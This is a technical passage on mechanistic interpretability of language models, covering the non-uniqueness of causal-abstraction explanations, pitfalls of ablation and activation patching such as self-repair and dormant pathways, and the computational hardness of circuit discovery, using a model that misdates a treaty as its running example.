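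A swap replaces one entry with the corresponding entry from another run, which typically makes a mixture of codes that no ordinary run produces. The map has not yet assigned any activations to that mixture, so whoever constructs the map can choose them. The mixture determines the values of the algorithm's variables after the swap, and therefore the algorithm's output. By the third assumption, some activations lead the network to that same output. There are uncountably many of them, so each new mixture can have its own. Assigning one of them to the mixture makes the network agree with the algorithm, and the same construction works in the next layer.

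The network agrees with the algorithm after every swap because the algorithm's answers are built into the map. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second one if they calculate with exact real numbers, which computers only approximate. The third can fail in models with very large vocabularies, but evidence from existing models suggests that they can still produce nearly every token. The fifth requires the model to solve the task, so the theorem is narrower than its popular summary, that any network can be matched to any algorithm. A model that gives the wrong date for a treaty does not solve the task of dating treaties. But someone explaining that failure is looking for an algorithm that reproduces the model's outputs,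 errors included. If the task is defined that way, the theorem applies to every algorithm that produces the same errors.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task.

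With flexible non-linear maps, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). These models were untrained, so they can't have learned the algorithm. The theorem doesn't cover them because they do not solve the task, which makes the result more worrying in practice than the proof alone. The maps were tested on new sentences, but with names that had appeared in their training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the scores were low.

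The choice of map can also change where a computation seems to happen. In a small network that compared two pairs of objects, the intermediate comparisons were detectable with linear maps in the early layers but largely not in the third. With non-linear maps, they were detectable in every layer.

### Allowing only linear mappings

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which have too little freedom to contain a whole algorithm. They are enough to find the information in a network if it is stored along directions in activation space.

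The Pythia experiments give this some support. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the names task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% at every stage, even before then. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end, as it should if the map detects something the model has learned. However, Sutter and colleagues concede that they can't turn this intuition into an argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the linear map had also learned part of the task.

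Researchers disagree about whether networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that holds a causal variable in a non-linear form, although small networks trained for the purpose do so. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means, since a circle lies in a plane that a linear map can pick out. If years are also arranged along a curve, a search for a single direction that represents "1724" could miss a real cause.

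Linear maps can also find causes that are not there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that they can combine causally unrelated features into a "parasite" that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. For example, a combination of "eighteenth century" and "northern treaty" might pass for a stored date. More flexible maps made parasites more likely, and one let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether its verb was singular or plural. Finding a parasite doesn't prove that the real feature is absent, because the network may represent it in a form the linear map can't reach.

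Restricting the maps also can't restore uniqueness by itself. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings for XOR by assigning steps directly to neurons, without rotating or otherwise transforming the activations. A linear restriction blocks the construction in the theorem but doesn't remove that ambiguity. It also makes any conclusion about the cause of a failure depend partly on an assumption about how the network stores information.

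### Asking more of an implementation

A network that matches an algorithm only through a contrived map may not really implement it. Philosophers debated a similar question long before language models existed. Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out that if implementation is defined loosely enough, claims that a physical system implements a computation become trivial. Others replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, written in part by proponents of causal abstraction, accepts that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues revives the problem even for causal definitions.

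One could require each of the algorithm's variables to have its own location in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions, and this still won't tell us where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction supplies the locations by dividing the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for the rest. Real networks may not divide up this way. When researchers looked for such groups of neurons in a network trained to compare pairs of objects, they found none until they rotated the activations. A strict definition can therefore reject an algorithm that the network uses in a distributed form, while a looser one again leaves us to choose how to map the network to the algorithm.

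Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two equally small explanations that are mirror images of each other, so a preference for simplicity could not decide between them. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for each component it leaves out, but they don't show that only one explanation would meet this requirement.

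*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* instead keeps the permissive definition. On this view, every network may well implement every suitable algorithm, but few of these implementations are explanatory. A good explanation helps predict what the system will do in new circumstances. For instance, if a model compares prices with a general algorithm, the explanation should still hold when the prices are in Turkish lira rather than dollars. The paper cites work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task.

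Researchers can test whether a map works on new kinds of input. Such a test would have exposed the maps that scored 100% on random Pythia models, which failed on unfamiliar names. The paper's claim that contrived maps are very hard to learn is only partly right. The paper notes that even multi-layered reversible networks failed, but in the small network that compared pairs of objects, this failure concerned one of three algorithms, and flexible maps came close to perfect scores on the other two.

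The requirement is much better at supporting an explanation of a general habit than of an isolated mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* grants that if we wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what more we could demand than a causal abstraction, but adds that we almost never want only that. Yet an investigation of one wrong date can come close to that case. If the model applies a regional pattern, researchers can test their account on hundreds of other treaties, real or invented. If it stored one wrong date for Halvern, they can test their account on little more than rewordings of the same question.

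### Counting equivalent explanations as one

Physicists can describe a swinging pendulum with forces that act at each moment or with a quantity defined over its whole path, and few of them worry about which description is true. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar pair, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The differences between some rival explanations of a network might be just as harmless.

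*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its method compares two models without an explanation of what either does. It makes variants of each model by changing components outside the known circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. It then checks whether variants of the same model have more similar activations than variants of different models. The score is near 1 if this check can't tell the two groups apart, and near 0 if it always can.

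The paper tested the method on networks with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Those with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average, but only 0.01 against the counting ones. The method also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the names task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, in line with earlier circuit analyses. A few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, for reasons that remain unclear.

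If a small model and a large one make the same mistake in the same way, researchers can study the small one, which could save a lot of work. But they must already have a circuit before they can use the method, and it assumes that linear comparisons of activations capture the differences that matter. More importantly, showing that two models make a mistake in the same way does not by itself identify the cause.

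Grouping explanations is also a problem when they would lead to different repairs. "The network stored 1724" and "the network stored 1742 but suppressed it" might agree on every swap that researchers have tried so far. Merging them would be reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the date, but not for someone about to edit a stored fact. Researchers also cannot obtain a unique answer by asking fewer questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that when at least one explanation answers every question correctly, dropping questions cannot shrink the set of perfect explanations.

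Even so, surviving explanations can support a firm conclusion if they have something in common. Suppose five explanations of the treaty error remain, and all include the same MLP but differ in which attention heads feed it. Researchers can then report that the MLP is part of the cause, given the kinds of explanation they considered, and leave open which heads feed it.

### Settling for prediction and control

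The least demanding reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it lets engineers predict and change what a model does. Méloux and colleagues treat this as a legitimate position, provided that people state their goals. They describe an exchange in which critics showed that swapping part of an activation can work by triggering a dormant pathway, one that the model doesn't normally use. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still allowed prediction and manipulation. Both positions were reasonable, because the two sides wanted different things from an explanation.

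Someone who asks why a model failed usually wants to know what it did when it failed. Suppose researchers correct a model's answer from 1724 to 1742 by setting a group of neurons to a particular value. Those neurons may have been irrelevant to the original error, and the new value may simply override whatever caused it. The theorem shows that a sufficiently flexible map allows perfect control in terms of any suitable algorithm, so such control can't be evidence for one algorithm over another. Overdetermination, in which redundant pathways can each produce the same output, makes the cause even harder to identify.

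The opposite position is that a network runs one particular algorithm and that researchers should find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not reject this position, but observes that it requires evidence that singles out that algorithm, so the problem of identifiability returns. The paper favours judging explanations by their usefulness for a stated purpose, but warns that this test can also produce false discoveries unless researchers compare the result with what the same method finds in a network that lacks the mechanism.

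The disagreement matters most when rival explanations recommend different actions. If the model applies a regional pattern, more training text about individual treaties might help. If it has stored a wrong date, the developers would do better to correct that date. A new experiment may decide between these explanations. Developers could correct the supposed stored fact and see whether the model still gives dates in the 1720s for other treaties from the region. Acting on either explanation before running such an experiment is risky. When no experiment that anyone cares about could separate two explanations, leaving the choice open does little harm.

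### From toy networks to language models

The enumeration experiments used networks with a handful of neurons, so their results may not carry over to models with billions of parameters. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why it would.

In their results, the number of explanations grew quickly with network size, which suggests that a language model should have vastly more of them. But the number fell when a network had to learn several tasks, and a language model learns a great many. Extending the two trends doesn't show which effect would be stronger in a language model. The theorem depends less on scale, since a large model meets its requirement for enough layers and neurons more easily than a small one. It concerns unrestricted maps, though, so it doesn't predict how many explanations would remain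 under the narrower standards that researchers normally apply.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests this more directly, using pretrained language models from three families and questions in ordinary language. For each question, it took the group of neurons that a researcher would report as the explanation and tested every subset of that group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The test searched only within the reported group, so it doesn't show how many alternatives exist elsewhere in the network.

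This pattern is a problem for the study of failures. Models often give wrong dates when they have no stored answer and guess, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. If the pattern holds for such errors, researchers will find more rival explanations for the answer "1724" when the model guessed it than when the model had stored it and gave it with confidence.

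## What removing or replacing a component shows

Suppose researchers remove one MLP from the model that dates the Treaty of Halvern to 1724 instead of 1742. Even if the model then gives the right year, the MLP may not have caused the error. If the model still gives 1724, the MLP may still have contributed to the error. This second case can arise even in a network with only two parts that matter.

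### Two pathways to one wrong date

Let A be a pathway that retrieves a stored wrong date, and B a pathway that applies a regional pattern. Each is enough to make the model output 1724:

error = A or B

If pathways A and B are both active, removing only one leaves the other in place, and the model still outputs 1724. In this simplest form of overdetermination, researchers who ablate one component at a time would credit neither pathway, although removing both stops the error.

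Now suppose that B is active on this question only when A is missing, so A alone produces the original error. Removing A activates B, and the answer stays at 1724. Removing B changes nothing because B was already inactive, and removing both stops the error. The three ablations give the same results as before, even though B played no part in the original error this time.

Two further experiments distinguish these situations. The first removes A while holding B at its value from the original run. The second copies that value of B into a run on a different treaty, which the model dates correctly.

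| Experiment | A and B both active | B on standby |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | still 1724 | still 1724 |
| Remove B | still 1724 | still 1724 |
| Remove A and B | error stops | error stops |
| Remove A, hold B at its original value | still 1724 | error stops |
| Copy B's original value into the other run | answer becomes 1724 | no change |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses the version in which both pathways are active. Three circuits reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly: A alone, B alone, and the two together. If A is switched on for an input that normally leaves both pathways off, the network produces the error. The circuit containing only B predicts no error, so it is ruled out. Doing the same with B rules out the circuit containing only A, leaving the circuit with both. The paper adds that this works because we know in advance which interventions to try. In a large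 network, redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts, and finding the right interventions is an open problem.

The direction of a patch matters for the same reason. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that corrupting components of a working run finds every part of a circuit when every part is needed, but only the output when the circuit has parallel alternatives. Restoring components in a corrupted run does the reverse.

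### Necessary, sufficient and actual causes

A component is necessary for an error if removing it stops the error while the rest of the network is free to respond. It is sufficient if activating it produces the error whatever the other components do. In both versions of the example, A and B are each sufficient and neither is necessary, so these terms can't distinguish the version in which B contributed to the error from the one in which it didn't. For that we need the concept of an actual cause, which is something that brought about a particular event on a particular occasion.

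Philosophers have long used cases of preemption to test theories of actual causation. In one, a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee hesitates. The victim would have died either way, but the trainee's shot caused the death. In a harder case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Unlike the supervisor, Billy did act, and his aim was good, so he differs from Suzy only in that his rock never hit the bottle. In both cases, if we judged causes by whether the outcome would have happened without them, we would wrongly rule out the real cause.

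Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. Under Halpern's later revision of that definition, a component's activity is an actual cause of an error if three conditions hold:

- The activity and the error both occurred.
- We can find other variables (possibly none) such that holding them at the values they actually had, and changing the component, would have prevented the error.
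- Nothing in the proposed cause is superfluous, so no smaller part of it would pass the same test.

When B is on standby, we hold it at "idle" and remove A. The error stops, so A is an actual cause and B is not. In the bottle example, we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. We can do this only if our description of the event includes whether each rock hit. Similarly, a description of a network in terms of whole layers can leave out the variable we need to identify the actual cause.

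When A and B are both active, switching off A while holding B at its actual value doesn't remove the error, because B produces it alone. The revised definition therefore counts A and B together as the cause, and each as part of it. The original definition allows us, under certain restrictions, to hold B at a value it did not have, so it counts each pathway as a separate cause. The number of causes can therefore depend on the definition, even when we know everything about the network.

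These distinctions may not matter much for a repair, because developers would have to disable both pathways in either version. They matter more for tracing the error to its training data. If B was only a backup, the data that produced A explains the error, and the data that produced B explains only why the error would persist if developers disabled only A.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also hold parts of a network fixed. They distinguish a component's total effect, measured while later components can respond, from its direct effect, measured with everything else held at its recorded value. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Measuring the direct effect avoids interference from backup components, but misses any effect the component has through later ones. They suggest using Halpern's framework to decide whether responsibility belongs to the original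 component or to those that compensate for its loss.

### How much language models compensate

Language models often have this kind of redundancy. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Then they measured the logit of the model's original answer, which is its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

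When McGrath and colleagues disabled a middle layer, a later attention layer often raised the original answer's logit more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. Together these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers called the attention layers' response the Hydra effect. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units, caused it, but this model's developers hadn't used dropout.

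Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing with single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

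Part of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before computing its scores, a model divides the final list of numbers by a measure of the list's overall size. Removing a head usually reduces this size, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

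The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the right name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, and the combined contribution of eight backup heads that earlier researchers had identified rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

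Gong and colleagues also ran the experiment that distinguishes an active pathway from a standby one. They removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their original outputs, which reduced the gap by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups' response sustains the behaviour. A sizeable gap remained, so other components must also support the right name.

Such backups are hard to find in an undisturbed model. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly idle backup can look the same as an irrelevant component to any method that scores components one at a time in the intact network. Their remedy is to measure each candidate twice:

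backup score = effect of removing it after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

This score ranks a known backup above another randomly chosen head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the score no longer identified the backups, so it doesn't merely reflect a disturbance to the model.

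Results outside this well-known circuit are weaker. The score's rank correlation with measured repair averaged only 0.12 across 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, although it was positive in 11. Someone must also supply the main components before the method can search for backups.

Some circuits seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then searched the rest of each model for a replacement and found almost nothing. The search could have missed a backup spread over very many connections, or one that a different test would reveal.

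### Backups or counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent backup components are already doing their usual work before anything is removed, although words such as "backup" and "repair" suggest that they detect a loss and respond to it. The researchers asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then adjusted these core neurons gradually, whereas earlier studies had simply removed components.

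Ahmad and colleagues describe the adjustment as a dose, λ. At λ = 1 a core neuron has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has its value for a matched statement with the opposite truth value. At λ = 0 it is halfway between. They found that the contribution of many later components roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution at λ = 0, and γ measures how strongly it responds to the core. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, and its contribution to the verdict rises as the core signal weakens. A standby component should instead stay flat until the signal falls far enough, then switch on. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well.

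For the treaty error, this means that a component that starts to favour 1724 after researchers remove A may have been suppressing that date before the removal. It would then be wrong to call the component a second cause of the error, and disabling it in the original model could make the error worse.

The evidence for counterweights is good but narrow. It comes mainly from one task, and from components that Ahmad and colleagues selected because their weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. In the names task, which they also examined, seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the law, all as counterweights. This fits the measurements by Gong and colleagues, in which the backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and so were never completely idle. However, a gradual response doesn't rule out true standby components elsewhere, and the fitted lines hold only within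 the normal range of activations.

The idea of a dose also helps explain a problem with removal. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero moves it past both the neutral value and the value for the false statement, to λ = −2. The same ablation would give another pair of statements a different dose. Two researchers who both report removing a neuron may therefore have changed the model in quite different ways.

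### Patches that wake an idle pathway

Replacing an activation can mislead in the opposite direction, by giving credit to something that played no part. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, studied patches that replace only part of an activation, namely its component along one direction. They built a network with three hidden units to show the problem. For an input x,

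hidden units = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the signal.

We can now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction that combines the first and second units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the second is the same in both. The patch splits this difference between them, adding 2 to each, so the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as one would expect from replacing the real signal, even though the patch did not change the third unit.

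Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the names task. They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and measured how much of the gap between the right and wrong names a patch removed. Patching an entire MLP layer increased the gap by 8%, but patching one direction inside that layer reduced it by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that had no connection to the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the running total that passes between layers reduced the gap by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after the same correction.

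Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that information in a real network will naturally extend into directions that later components ignore, so an overlap with those directions does not show that a finding is false. To demonstrate this, they applied the test to the third unit of the small network, which carries the real signal. After they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the patch from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8, so the genuine pathway failed the test.

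This result depends on whether the remaining part of the direction is rescaled. Wu and colleagues kept it at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as the usual formula for a patch requires, makes the output 5 again, but it also gives 5 for the misleading direction. The test therefore can't tell the two directions apart in the small network under either convention, and the objection stands in a modified form. It has less bearing on GPT-2, where an MLP layer has hundreds of output dimensions.

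Wu and colleagues also point out that the suspicious patch in GPT-2 changed the model's actual choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share one function, and that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

A patch that works through a dormant pathway is poor evidence about why the model gave the date 1724, because that pathway was dormant when the error occurred. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the whole component that contains it has none, researchers should suspect a dormant pathway before they name a cause.

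### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether the place where an experiment locates a fact in a model is also the best place to correct it. It found that the fact's location, as measured by patching, was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit. Many earlier studies had checked their results by editing the component they had found and confirming that the model's behaviour changed. The paper argues that this check does not show whether stronger evidence for a location predicts a more successful edit, whether the edit has to be made there, or whether another location would have worked better.

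Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for how editing a layer can change a fact that the layer never stored. A common way to edit a fact is a rank-one edit, a very simple change to one weight matrix that makes a particular pattern of activations produce a different output. They show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so the edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway in the layer.

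After such an edit to the date of the Treaty of Halvern, the model might still make the old error when a question depends on the date indirectly, such as which treaty came first. Makelov and colleagues cite studies in which edits to one fact often failed to carry over to related facts.

### What stronger experiments add

Joint ablations are the obvious response to redundancy. For two components, researchers can calculate an interaction:

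interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

In the treaty example, removing A or B alone has no effect, so the whole effect of removing both comes from their interaction. Joint ablation therefore shows that A and B are alternatives, but not whether B was active or on standby. To determine that, researchers also need to hold B at its original value. They must also choose which components to ablate together.

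Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the standard measure of a component's effect includes how that effect depends on other components. In GPT-2's circuit for the names task, this caused the measure to miss some components and exaggerate the importance of others. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) adds that patching one site at a time generally can't reveal whether two heads interact. It proposes running the missing interventions to measure whether a head's effect carries over, instead of assuming it.

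Replacing an activation with its value from another input keeps the network closer to its normal range than setting it to zero does. Rushing and Nanda examined one head on the tokens where it mattered most. Zeroing the head made the model amplify the remaining contributions on every one of these tokens, while using values from other inputs did so on about 91% of them. But a value that is normal for one component may still be abnormal in combination with the other activations in the run. The size of the change also depends on which input supplied the value, so researchers have to average over many replacements.

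Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that interactions grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. A smaller change therefore gives a cleaner measurement but may not be enough to correct the error researchers want to explain.

Testing a patch on new inputs shows whether it works beyond the example used to find it. Wu and colleagues criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues found a direction using a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only copy over the answer from the other run. A direction that also works for treaties that weren't used to find it is more likely to represent something general, such as a region or a century.

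An experiment that works across many inputs doesn't establish which pathway was active for one of them. Rushing and Nanda measured which neurons compensated most for the loss of one attention head, and no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. To explain why the model dated Halvern to 1724, researchers would have to repeat the removal and holding experiments on the prompt that produced that date.

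## How hard the right explanation is to compute

Researchers might agree that the right explanation of the wrong date is the smallest circuit that still outputs 1724 when it runs alone on the question about the Treaty of Halvern. Such a circuit must exist, because the whole network gives that output and has finitely many parts, but the researchers still have to find it.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Each of these 156 components is either in a circuit or not, so there are 2¹⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶, possible circuits. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years. If we count each of the 36,864 neurons in the MLP blocks as a component, the number of possible circuits has more than 11,000 digits.

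A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. There are more than 10²⁷⁰ ways to order 156 names, yet a computer can alphabetise them almost instantly, because sorting has a shortcut that avoids checking every order. The search for circuits would be just as manageable if it had such a shortcut.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. If the time grows with the square of the number of neurons, doubling that number quadruples the search time. If the time grows exponentially, adding a few neurons can quadruple it.

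The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that are tractable in this sense. The class NP contains those for which a "yes" is quick to check given the right evidence. For example, the question of whether a network has a circuit of at most 50 neurons that reproduces its output on a given input is in NP, because we can check a proposed circuit by running it once and comparing the outputs. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

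Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that this circuit problem is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. One can see why by turning a known NP-complete problem, deciding whether a party includes k guests who all know each other, into a search for circuits. The network for this search has an input neuron, a neuron for each guest, a neuron for each pair of guests who know each other, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron is active only if both guests' neurons are active. The output neuron is active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are active, which is the number of pairs in a group of k.

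For a group of four, a working circuit needs six pair neurons. It needs only four guest neurons if four guests all know each other, and more otherwise. Adding the input and output neurons brings the smallest possible total to 12, so the network has a working circuit of at most 12 neurons exactly when four guests all know each other. Anyone with a fast way to find small circuits could use it to solve the party problem for groups of any size.

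The problem gets harder if the circuit has to match the network on every input. If each input is 100 bits long, a proposed circuit has to match the network on about 10³⁰ inputs. A single mismatch refutes the circuit, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that there is none. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this version is complete for the level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Problems at that level have the form "there is a circuit such that, for every input, it agrees with the network". As far as anyone knows, this version would remain hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly.

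How many parts an explanation needs can also depend on the range of inputs it must cover. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example that removes parts of the input rather than internal components. A digit classifier reads 16 image blocks, each of which takes one of four values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out images, but preserving the predictions on all 4.3 billion combinations of block values took 15. The classifier was a decision tree, so Simas could work out the second number from its structure without running every combination. For a compact circuit without such a known structure, Simas proves that checking even one removal is as hard as showing that an NP search has no solution.

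### Sufficient, ablated, patched and necessary circuits

Adolfi and colleagues also analysed other kinds of circuit that researchers look for. Each circuit in this table may have at most k neurons.

| Kind of circuit | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: reproduces the output by itself | NP-complete | complete for the next level |
| Ablated: its removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
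| Patched: inserting its activations from another input produces that input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary: shares a neuron with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |

None of these problems is harder than the next level, but for those marked only "NP-hard" the exact difficulty is still open.

Choosing which components to ablate is hard because there are so many possible sets, even though testing each one takes a single run. GPT-2 small's 156 components form 620,620 sets of three, which is a manageable number of experiments, but about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ sets of ten.

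Necessary circuits are useful because removing one disables every sufficient circuit, including backups. If two pathways with no neuron in common can each produce 1724, a necessary circuit must include at least one neuron from each. But to confirm that a set of neurons is necessary, researchers must rule out every pathway that avoids it, including ones they haven't found.

Counting the sufficient circuits of a given size is also hard, so researchers have no generally fast way to tell whether the circuit they found is one of a few or one of thousands. Méloux and colleagues could count 85 perfect circuits for XOR because their network had only a few neurons.

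### Settling for approximate answers or shallow networks

Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for all four kinds of circuit in the table, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to find one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, even though such a circuit might be good enough. Researchers also can't get as close as they like, in percentage terms, by accepting a longer but still tractable running time. Allowing an algorithm to be wrong in a few cases, to be right only with high probability, or to be fast only with high probability doesn't help either.

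For sufficient circuits, the proofs rule out an efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the smallest size, but they don't by themselves rule out one that guarantees a circuit at most, say, ten times that size. For ablated and necessary circuits, they rule out guaranteeing any fixed multiple.

Limiting the number of layers is not enough to avoid the exponential running time. The party network, for example, has four layers however many guests there are. Adolfi and colleagues found that sufficient circuits remain hard to find even when the depth, the numbers of input and output neurons, the largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small. This result depends on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, but one that complexity theorists widely believe. Limiting both depth and width does help, but only because it limits the total number of neurons, which makes it feasible to try every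 subset.

### Circuits with one known breaking point

Some weaker requirements are tractable. The most useful is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. The other neurons may or may not be needed.

Finding a breaking point takes very few tests. Suppose we list GPT-2 small's 156 components in any order and remove them from the front of the list. With none removed, the model outputs 1724, and we can assume that with all of them removed it doesn't. We first test the circuit with the first 78 removed. If it still outputs 1724, we remove more, and otherwise we remove fewer, halving the remaining range each time. After at most eight tests, we have two neighbouring circuits, one that works and one that fails. The breaking point is the single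 component by which they differ.

The method always succeeds, because the output has to change somewhere between the full network and the empty one. However, ordering the components differently may give a different circuit and breaking point, and either circuit may include dozens of components that contribute nothing. The same approach works for patching. It is unknown how hard either problem is when the result must hold for all inputs.

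Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four degrees of minimality with a small example. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and it combines six components with XOR:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. Several circuits do the same:

- {v₁, v₆} is quasi-minimal. Removing v₁ breaks it, but removing v₆ changes nothing.
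- {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal, which means that removing any single component breaks it. Removing v₂ and v₃ together does not.
- {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, because no smaller selection from it works.
- {v₁} is cardinally minimal, since no working circuit has fewer components.

(The paper's own example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, is a mistake: removing any one of the five breaks it, so it is locally minimal too.)

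The smallest circuit isn't necessarily the best explanation. In this network, v₂ and v₄ together compute the same answer as v₁ by a different route, and all three are active in the full network. Finding the smallest circuit would not show whether the other route also contributed to a failure.

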